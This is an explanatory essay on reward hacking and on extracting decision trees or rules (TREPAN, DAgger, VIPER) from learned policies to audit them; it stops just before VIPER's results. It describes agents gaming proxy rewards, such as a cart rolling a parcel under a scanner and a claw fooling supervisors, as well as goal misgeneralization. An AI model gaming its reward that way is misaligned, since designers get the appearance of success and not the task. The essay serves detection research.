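# Extracting symbolic rules from learned policies to detect reward hacking

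## Policies, proxy rewards and extracted rules

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, and even a small network has thousands of parameters, far too many to read as a plan. The reward is a formula that somebody wrote or fitted. If it is wrong, the agent can score very well through behaviour that nobody wanted, and neither the score nor the network's weights will show it. Rule extraction may help by replacing the network with a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program that acts almost the same and that a person can read. The evidence on whether reading it exposes the unwanted behaviour is patchy.

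### States, actions, return and value

At each step, the agent takes an action based on its state, which is a description of its situation, then receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a function that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent acts partly at random. The return is the total reward from an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Most algorithms multiply later rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

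*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses an example with five squares in a column. The agent can move up or down from the three middle squares (s1, s2 and s3, from top to bottom), and the episode ends when it enters either end square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0, so the best policy is to move down from every middle square.

Two functions measure how good a state is. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. For the best policy and γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

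| State | V | Q for down | Q for up | Cost of one wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| s3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

One wrong action in s2 or s3 wastes two steps. One wrong action in s1 ends the episode with no reward, which makes s1 a critical state, meaning a state in which a wrong action loses much of the future return. Repeating an error in s3 can also lose the whole reward. A policy that always moved up from s3 would go back and forth between s3 and s2 forever and receive no reward, even though it picks the right action in two of the three squares. Counting matching actions can therefore overstate how well an imitation of a policy performs.

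### Reward hacking

The agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy through behaviour that fails the designer's aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that human supervisors rewarded for grabbing a ball with a simulated claw. The policy placed the claw between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it.

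A hypothetical warehouse cart, which will serve as an example later, is meant to carry parcels from the shelves to a truck. A scanner hangs over the aisle just before the truck, and the designer gives the cart 1 point whenever the scanner reads a label, since a parcel that passes the scanner normally ends up on the truck. The cart learns to roll one parcel back and forth under the scanner all day, which earns it a very high return but leaves the truck empty.

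The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains a π and a π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms that scores better on the proxy is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other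 two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes all policies, even random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. Their proof uses counts of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other. When the set of policies extends in every direction around the starting policy, that change leads to another policy in the set.

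For any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the minor condition on visit counts. The result does not help the designer much, since the proxy actually in use may still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. If nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, studying the reward function cannot settle whether a particular agent exploits it, so someone has to examine the policy or its behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition, which is closer to what people mean when they accuse a particular agent of reward hacking. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it, the definition starts from a proxy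 that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For the cart, the reference policy might be a human driver, who gets at least some parcels onto the truck.

### Goal misgeneralization and shortcuts

An agent can also go wrong under a correct reward. Suppose the designer of the cart corrects the reward formula to give 1 point for each parcel on the truck, and the truck always parks at the north door during training. When the truck later parks at the south door, the cart still avoids every obstacle but leaves its parcels on the floor at the north door. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a wrong goal that coincided with the right one in training.

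*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The paper's formal definition has two conditions: the agent gets low reward in the new environment, and its path looks more like that of an agent pursuing a goal than that of an arbitrary policy. The paper doesn't specify how low the reward must be, a gap that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

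Goal misgeneralization requires an agent to stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent has lost its skill and pursues nothing in particular.

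A shortcut is reliance on a feature that merely correlates with the one that matters. Suppose the cart must also stop for people. The aisle lamps have motion sensors, so in training a lamp was lit whenever someone stood nearby, and the policy learned to rely on the lamp instead of the cart's own range sensor. If a bulb fails, the cart does not stop. This failure comes from a bad cue, not a rival goal. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example outside reinforcement learning. They trained a network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new images made the same way, but did no better than guessing once position no longer predicted the shape.

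Shortcuts, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking overlap, and the literature does not keep them separate. The cart's north door is both a misleading cue and a wrong goal. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a shortcut and give the example of an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats reward hacking as shortcut learning inside the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) treats an Atari agent with a bad cue and another with a badly chosen reward side by side.

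A reward hack already fails to do what the designer wanted in the training environment, so anyone who can count the parcels on the truck can detect it without reading any rules. The wrong door and the lamp cause no problems until the environment changes, so training scores won't reveal them. Reading rules can therefore add more in those two cases, but success there is only indirect evidence that it would expose a reward hack.

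### One policy in three notations

The state of the cart that rolls under the scanner could include a quantity named position, the cart's distance in metres from the shelves, with the scanner at 10 and the truck at 14. A state described in named quantities instead of pixels is called symbolic. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a symbolic state for the video game Pong, with the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and the two paddles.

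The network that drives the cart is the teacher (many papers write "oracle" or "expert"). Someone records what it does in a large number of states and fits a decision tree to the record. The result is the extracted policy, and it might look like this:

```
position < 9?
  yes: drive forward
  no:  position > 11?
         yes: reverse
         no:  roll on
```

To use the tree, start at the top, answer the question and follow the branch until it ends in an action. Each path from the top to an action is one rule, so the same policy is also a list of three:

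- If position is below 9, drive forward.
- If position is above 11, reverse.
- If position is from 9 to 11, roll on at the present speed.

Or, as code:

```
def act(position):
    if position < 9:
        return "drive forward"
    if position > 11:
        return "reverse"
    return "roll on"
```

All three give the same action at every position. Tracing those actions by hand shows that the cart drives out from the shelves, rolls from 9 to 11, reverses, rolls back to 9 and drives out again. It passes the scanner on every leg and never reaches 14.

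### What detection by rules requires

The example makes it look easy because everything in it works. To catch a real agent this way, five things have to hold:

1. The rules match the network.
2. A person can read them.
3. The features have meaning.
4. The reader knows what the task was for.
5. A test confirms the suspicion.

Most evidence bears on one or two of these. Theory and fidelity measurements address how well the rules match the network, while tree sizes and studies of human readers address how easily people can understand the rules. Experiments in altered environments provide the test. A case report can cover every step, but it is weak evidence that a reader could find the fault if that reader already knew about it. Features are hardest to define for language models, because text comes with no ready list of named quantities.

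Fidelity, the usual measure of how well an extracted policy matches its teacher network, is the share of states in which the two choose the same action. An auditor who suspects the network of reward hacking inspects the extracted tree instead, so disagreement in a few critical states can invalidate conclusions about the network while barely lowering fidelity. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) treats this mismatch as a reason to train the tree directly, using a method named SYMPOL, so that the policy being inspected is the one that acts. This removes the mismatch but produces a new agent, so it can't show whether an already trained network is reward hacking.

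Decision tree policies become harder to read as they grow. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tree that balances a pole has four paths and is easy to follow. A tree for the harder task of swinging the pole up before balancing it has 29 nodes. According to the paper, this tree may be too large to interpret exactly, although parts of it still make sense, such as two subtrees that mirror each other.

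The usefulness of an extracted rule also depends on its vocabulary. "If pixel 2,816 is brighter than 0.4, reverse" is short but useless. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents named objects, positions and distances, but the objects came from a near-perfect tool that reads them out of the game's memory, and few tasks outside games have such a tool. A missing name can do more harm than a meaningless one, because it can hide a shortcut. Suppose that the cart's symbolic state has no entry for the lamp. A tree fitted to the lamp-driven network will use the range sensor instead, which almost always agrees with the lamp, and the extracted rule will be "if a person is near, stop", even though the network is responding to the lamp.

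Even a faithful, short and well-named tree needs a reader who knows what the policy is meant to do. Someone who doesn't know about the truck at 14 metres could take the cart's tree for a sensible controller that keeps the cart near the 10-metre mark. Strangeness is also a poor guide to whether a rule is reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the same optimization process produces both exploits and discoveries. Their example of a discovery is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, and a reader looking for odd rules would have flagged it, but it helped win the game.

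Extracted rules still need testing, as saliency maps do. These maps highlight the parts of the screen on which an agent's choice seems to depend, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) concludes that they are good for raising hypotheses, which experimenters must then check by intervening in the environment. Rules are more exact than highlights, but an extracted tree can also point to the wrong input. If the lamp and the range sensor agree in 99 states out of 100 and the network uses the sensor, a tree that tests the lamp will match the network nearly as well as one that tests the sensor, and the fitting procedure may pick either. The rule "if the lamp is lit, stop" could thus wrongly suggest that the network relies on the lamp. Switching off the lamp while something person-sized stands in the aisle would show whether it does.

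## Rule extraction from classifiers, from link-by-link search to TREPAN

Researchers first extracted rules from classifiers, networks that sort each input into one of a few classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. A classifier takes no actions, and every input has a correct answer that its output can be compared with. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the subject to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and needed a way to explain their conclusions. The early methods derived rules from the network's weights. TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, ignores the weights and fits a decision tree to the network's answers, much as the tree was fitted to the cart's recorded actions.

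### Searching the links of one unit

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights of their links, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The unit's output is close to 1 ("on") when the sum is well above the threshold and close to 0 ("off") when it is well below. Weight-reading methods assume that every unit is nearly always on or off. Each unit can then be treated as a yes-or-no rule, and extraction means finding the combinations of inputs that switch it on.

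Suppose a network in the cart's warehouse selects parcels for workers to inspect by hand. One of its units has a threshold of 3 and four inputs, each 1 if true and 0 if false.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Torn label | 2 |
| Crushed corner | 2 |
| Loose tape | 2 |
| Already inspected | −2 |

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) explain subset search using a unit with this pattern of weights, three equal and one opposite. The search tries increasingly large sets of conditions and keeps a set only if it switches the unit on whatever the other inputs are.

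- **One condition.** A torn label adds 2, which is below 3. No single condition is enough.
- **Two conditions.** A torn label and a crushed corner add up to 4, but an earlier inspection would bring the sum down to 2. One fault and no earlier inspection give only 2. No pair is enough.
- **Three conditions.** All three faults give 6, and still 4 after an earlier inspection. Any two faults with no earlier inspection give 4, and the third fault could only raise the sum. All four sets of three work.
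- **Four conditions.** The full set works too, but the shorter rules already cover it.

The search therefore returns four rules, such as "if the label is torn, the corner is crushed and nobody has inspected the parcel, pick it out". All four are cases of a single M-of-N rule: pick out the parcel if at least M = 3 of the N = 4 conditions hold.

With four links there are only 16 sets of conditions to try, because each condition is either in the set or out of it. With n links there are 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 links and a trillion for 40. The sign of a link's weight at least shows which way that input pushes the unit. A search that runs straight from the network's inputs to its outputs can't rely on these signs, because the hidden units in between can make an input push either way. A rule may then need an input to be true, need it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ possible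 rules, as Craven explains in the doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion.

Limiting rule length makes the search feasible, but the output can still be unreadable. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

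### M-of-N extraction

Towell and Shavlik avoided most of the search by looking for M-of-N rules directly. Their method has six steps:

1. Sort the links into each unit into groups with similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete any group that makes no difference to whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
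5. Write what is left of each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule where possible, so that it only counts conditions.

Their example is a unit with seven links, four of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. One large link and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large links alone add up to 12.2. The threshold lies between these sums, so the small links never affect whether the unit activates. The method deletes them and leaves the rule "at least 2 of these 3" for the large links.

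Grouping worked well partly because Towell and Shavlik had built their networks from rough rules in biology textbooks and papers, then trained them on examples. The weights therefore started in clusters and mostly stayed there, and each hidden unit kept a recognisable meaning. A network that starts from random weights, as most agents' networks do, has neither advantage. Craven points out that its hidden units often take intermediate values, and that it may spread one concept over many units, so a rule about a single unit may mean nothing to a reader.

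One test problem was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Subset search produced an average of 322 rules. The M-of-N method reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules, although Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky". The rules did show that the network had stopped using a certain twist in the DNA, which the biologists' rules had required along with two binding sites. The extracted rules mentioned only the binding sites. An auditor hopes for this kind of discovery, but here the reader had the original rules for comparison.

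### How TREPAN grows a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a trained network without examining its weights. TREPAN queries the network by running it on an input and recording the output class. In ordinary tree learning, fewer and fewer training examples reach the lower parts of a growing tree, so the tests there are based on very little data. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can generate new inputs and label them with an unlimited number of queries.

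The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their true labels with the network's answers.
2. Begin with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf where further growth could raise fidelity most.
4. Create artificial examples that would reach this leaf, and label them with the network, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with.
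5. Find the M-of-N test that best separates the classes, and split the leaf with it.
6. Close a new leaf if the network almost certainly gives nearly all inputs there the same class.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when no open leaves remain or the tree has 15 tests.

In step 3, each leaf gets the score

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the leaf and the network agree. Suppose 60% of inputs reach one leaf, which matches the network on 95% of them, and 10% reach another, which matches on 60%. The scores are 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the second leaf grows first.

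This is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of tests, but it gives rare cases low priority. A leaf that is always wrong but is reached by only one input in a thousand scores 0.001. If those inputs are an agent's critical states, TREPAN may reach its size limit before it corrects the leaf.

TREPAN creates an artificial example for a leaf by picking a random value for each feature, with common values more likely, and making sure the example passes every test on the path to that leaf. It largely ignores dependencies between features, so it can produce combinations that never occur. Craven measured the effect of the artificial examples by switching them off. Fidelity fell clearly in three of six problems, including heart disease, but rose from 89.3% to over 95% in telephone fault diagnosis, where many features are linked.

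To build the M-of-N tests in step 5, TREPAN starts from the best single-feature test and then tries adding conditions one at a time. From "torn label", it could move to "at least 1 of torn label and crushed corner" or to "both torn label and crushed corner". It keeps a change if the new test separates the classes better.

### The original results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages of test examples not used to train the networks or build the trees, and size is the average number of tests in a tree.

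| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN size | C4.5 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every problem, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, but that count understates their complexity because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. Craven's thesis shows a typical tree for the protein-coding problem with two tests. The first checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Few readers could say what pattern such a tree detects. Craven and Shavlik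 used size as a proxy for comprehensibility, which they found hard to measure, and did not test whether readers understood the trees.

### A taxonomy and four criteria

*Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) provided the classification of rule-extraction methods that the field adopted. In Zhou's summary, decompositional methods extract rules from each unit of the network and then combine the rules, as subset search does. Pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs directly to its outputs, as TREPAN does. Eclectic methods mix the two.

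The survey also set out four criteria for judging extracted rules:

- **Fidelity:** how often the rules give the same answer as the network.
- **Accuracy:** how often the rules give the correct answer on new examples.
- **Consistency:** whether rules extracted after different training runs classify new examples in the same way.
- **Comprehensibility:** how few rules there are, and how few conditions each one has.

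Consistency is a weaker test than an auditor would like because it compares the rules' outputs, not the rules themselves. For the cart, one run might produce the rule "if the lamp is lit, stop" and another "if a person is near, stop". The two rules would count as consistent because they almost always agree, but only the lamp rule points to a shortcut.

### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Researchers commonly reported both fidelity and accuracy and tried to raise both. Zhou showed that this is often impossible. Write N(x) for the network's answer to input x, R(x) for the rules' answer and h(x) for the correct one. Then

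fidelity = 1 − P[R(x) ≠ N(x)] and accuracy = 1 − P[R(x) ≠ h(x)],

where P is the share of test inputs for which the statement in brackets is true. Now take an input that the network gets wrong. If the rules repeat the mistake, they lose accuracy, and if they correct it, they lose fidelity. For a network that is right on 90 inputs out of 100, perfectly faithful rules have an accuracy of 90%, and perfectly accurate rules have a fidelity of 90%.

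Zhou says the choice between fidelity and accuracy depends on what the rules are for. Someone who wants a readable replacement for the network should aim only for accuracy, while someone who wants to know how the network works should aim only for fidelity. An auditor looking for reward hacking needs fidelity, because the rules must preserve the network's faults. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, adds that rules which do better than the network are "an actively bad result" for this purpose, because they can hide its limitations. If the tree for the cart drove every parcel to the truck, it would be a better policy than the network but useless as evidence about how the network works.

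Extracted rules tend not to reproduce the network's mistakes. On one of Towell and Shavlik's DNA problems, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples overall, including 95% of those it classified correctly but only 31% of those it got wrong. On the promoter problem, they agreed on 98% of the correctly classified examples and 10% of the misclassified ones. Networks make few mistakes on their own training examples, so the low figures probably rest on few cases. Towell and Shavlik attribute the lower agreement on mistakes to extraction deleting weak links that had fitted quirks of the training data.

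They also ran tests on artificial problems whose correct rule they knew. In all but one of the variants they compared, the extracted rules became perfect with less training data than the network needed. At that stage, a person reading the rules would have missed the mistakes the network was still making.

The results for TREPAN allow a similar check on unseen examples. When there are only two classes and the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. For promoters, they disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, and the tree's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower. The network was therefore right in about 8.65 of those 14.3 points and the tree in about 5.65. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all examples, so the tree corrected 5.65 points of its mistakes and repeated the other 3.75, or about 40%. By the same calculation, the trees repeated about 58% of the network's mistakes for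 protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. Fidelity on the four problems ranged only from 86% to 96%, so it was a poor guide to the share of mistakes a tree would repeat.

However, a reward hack can be systematic, unlike a classifier's mistakes, which are often scattered. The cart spends all day under the scanner, so nearly every recorded state shows the behaviour, and a tree that left it out would have very low fidelity. A tree is more likely to miss an exploit that the agent uses only in rare states, because leaving it out would barely lower fidelity.

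### Larger networks and agents

Craven notes that methods that read a network's weights tend to produce more rules as the number of units grows, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any number of layers. Craven applied it to groups of 20 networks that classified telephone faults by voting. Each group had more than 10,000 weights and thresholds, but the extracted trees averaged fewer than ten tests.

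Deep networks that play games have been harder to compress without loss. Bewley describes an experiment in which Coppens and colleagues fitted trees to an agent that played a Mario game. As the trees grew, their reward levelled off at about 30% below the agent's. Adding a seventh layer of tests doubled the size of the tree without improving it.

Craven had already tried TREPAN on an agent in 1996. Crites and Barto had used reinforcement learning to train a network to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, where it decided whether a car should stop at the next floor or continue. Craven recorded 16,623 of its decisions and extracted a tree with four tests and 14 conditions. On new recordings, the tree chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of states, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements came in states where the network's Q values for stopping and continuing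 were nearly equal, so by the network's estimates the choice made little difference. These results are encouraging, but the network was in control in all of the recordings, so they don't show how well the tree would control the elevators itself.

Unlike a classifier's answer, an agent's action affects which input comes next. If the tree replaces the network and makes one different choice, it can reach a state the network never visited, where it has no data to support its rules, and further errors can take it further away. Suppose a tree fitted to the cart's record fails to reverse the cart once, and the cart rolls past 12 metres. The network always turned back before that point, so the record contains no examples of what to do there. The tree might keep the cart going to the truck and deliver the parcel, and anyone watching would see no sign of the hack.

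In one of Bewley's experiments, trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees chose the right action in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes when used to drive.

Agents also have no correct answers to be scored against because, as Bewley points out, a task rewards whole sequences of actions and not single ones. The closest equivalent of accuracy is the return, but very different policies can earn the same return, so a matching return is poor evidence of a matching strategy. Fidelity is ambiguous too, because it depends on which states are counted. These could be the states the network visits, the states the tree visits when it is in control, or a selection that someone considers important, such as critical states. Bewley uses the network's own states as the default for studying the network. Training on the tree's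 states usually makes the tree a better controller, but it also devotes more of the tree to situations that the network may never face.

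## Extracting a decision tree from a policy with VIPER

VIPER is a popular algorithm for turning a trained policy into a decision tree. It addresses the problem the cart's tree had past 12 metres, where there was no data on the network's actions. VIPER builds on DAgger, an earlier algorithm that puts the tree in control during training and labels the states it reaches with the actions the trained policy would take. VIPER also weights each state so that the tree is most likely to be right where a mistake would lose the most reward.

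### Why copying the teacher's record fails

Fitting a tree to a record of the teacher's actions, as in the cart example, is a form of behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the worst case. Suppose the tree disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the teacher's states, and an episode lasts T steps. Once its first wrong action has led it off the record, the tree may be wrong at every remaining step. At each of the T steps there is a chance of about ε of a first mistake, which can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach

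T × ε × T = T²ε.

At a rate of one error per 10,000 states, a 1,000-step episode would have 0.1 errors on average if errors were isolated, but could have 100 if they compounded. The loss does grow this fast on some tasks, so behaviour cloning has no better general guarantee.

Recording the teacher for longer does not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human driver. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because its training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

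### How DAgger repairs it

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", starts with one round of behaviour cloning. It then runs the imitator, collects the states it reaches, and labels each one with the action the teacher would take. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new imitator to the whole set, and repeats the process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's role as checking the learner's actions and correcting those it disagrees with. This is tedious for a human teacher, but a neural network can label any number of states, as one did for TREPAN.

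If the cart rolls on to 12.5 metres under the tree's control, DAgger runs the network on that state. If the network outputs "reverse", the next tree learns from this example and is more likely to turn the cart back, which preserves the hack. However, the network never drove the cart past 12 metres, so its output there may be arbitrary. The label shows how the network responds to an unfamiliar state, not how it behaves when it controls the cart.

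In the kart game, DAgger's imitator almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. In Mario, the best version covered an average of 3,030 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage. That version sometimes gave control back to the teacher in the early rounds, which got Mario unstuck and produced more varied data.

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound. Let ε now be the imitator's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the imitator controls the first t steps of an episode and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the imitator one more step changes the expected return only if it disagrees with the teacher at that step. This happens with probability ε on average and costs at most u. Going from no steps to all T steps therefore costs at most

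u × T × ε.

If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can forfeit the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. DAgger counts every disagreement equally, so it gives no extra weight to the critical states where a mistake does this much damage.

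### VIPER step by step

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed DAgger to take the cost of mistakes into account. VIPER needs the teacher's policy, its Q function, and an environment in which to run episodes. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty record and put the teacher in control.
2. Run M episodes and note every state. From the second round on, the latest tree is in control.
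3. Label each state with the teacher's action.
4. Add these examples to the record from all earlier rounds.
5. Draw a new training set from the record, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a).
6. Fit a decision tree to that training set.
7. After N rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

The weight in step 5 is the difference in return between the teacher's action and the worst possible action in a state. In the column of five squares, which has only two actions, the weight is the return lost by one wrong move, which is 0.81 in s1, 0.17 in s2 and 0.19 in s3. If the record contains each square equally often, about 69% of the new training set will come from s1. The weights use the return the teacher was trained on, so if the teacher's reward is flawed, they are based on proxy return.

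Step 6 uses CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. CART tries every feature and threshold, picks the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It never revises a test after choosing it. Copying a state many times into the training set makes errors on that state count more, so CART tends to use its tests on the heavily weighted states.

Many teachers have no Q function because their training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the log probability that the teacher takes action a in state s. A state then gets a high weight if it has an action that the teacher almost never takes. The weight reflects how strongly the teacher prefers some actions to others, which may be a poor guide to how much the choice of action affects the return.

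### The return bound and a misleading agreement score

The theory behind VIPER starts from a more exact loss than the weight in step 5. For each state, this loss is

V(s) − Q(s, the tree's action),

which is what the tree's own choice costs if the teacher acts from then on. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over an episode, averaged over the episodes the tree produces, is exactly the gap between the teacher's expected return and the tree's. A tree could disagree with the teacher everywhere and have a gap of zero, if all its choices were equally good.

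The tree's choice is hard to optimize directly, so the algorithm uses an upper limit on the loss: zero if the tree agrees with the teacher, and the full weight of the state if it does not. Bastani and colleagues call DAgger with this weighted loss Q-DAGGER. Write J for expected return, as before, and ε for the average weighted error of the best available policy over the states collected in all rounds. With enough rounds, Q-DAGGER very probably finds a policy with

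J(extracted policy) ≥ J(teacher) − Tε − a small term.

There is no separate factor u, because each error is already weighted by how much harm it does in the state where it occurs. If the extracted policy is accurate in the critical states, the loss grows in proportion to T, even when a single mistake there would be disastrous. The proof requires a loss that is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the policy's parameters. Decision trees do not meet this condition, so VIPER applies the same idea without the guarantee.

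To show that counting agreements can favour the wrong policy, Bastani and colleagues constructed an example with a row of squares. In a version with 19 squares, numbered from −9 to 9, the agent starts at 0 and an episode has 30 steps. Moving down from square −8 earns 30. Square 9, at the far right, earns slightly less, say 29.5. Square −9 earns nothing, and the episode ends after either end square. The teacher walks left to −8 and then moves down. Compare two simple imitators:

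| Policy | Moves that match the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |
| Teacher | all | 30 |

The policy that always moves left takes the same actions as the teacher until square −8, where it walks past the prize. The policy that always moves right chooses a different action from the teacher at almost every step but still reaches a large reward. The exact loss ranks the two correctly because it is 30 for the first policy, from its one mistake, and only 0.5 for the second, from the step where turning back is no longer possible.

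VIPER's weights would not correct the ranking in this example. Moving down from any square other than −8 ends the episode with nothing, so the worst action reduces the return by 30 in every square from −8 to 8. All of these states get the same weight, and the policy that always moves left still has the lower weighted error. The weights help when some states are much more dangerous than others, but they can't distinguish a harmless deviation from a disastrous one in the same state. Dpic, the method in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021), avoids this by choosing each test in the tree according to how much return the resulting actions would lose, as well as whether they match the teacher's.

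In the row of squares, the policy that always moves right is the better replacement for the teacher, but an auditor who read it would be wrong about which end the teacher was heading for.

### Sizes and scores

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks. In Atari Pong, the teacher worked from the screen image, while the tree received a few numbers describing the position and motion of the ball and the agent's own paddle. Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. In cart-pole, a cart has to balance a pole, and in half-cheetah, a simulated robot has to run. Each leaf counts as one rule in the figures below. A tree of yes-or-no tests has half as many leaves as nodes, rounded up.

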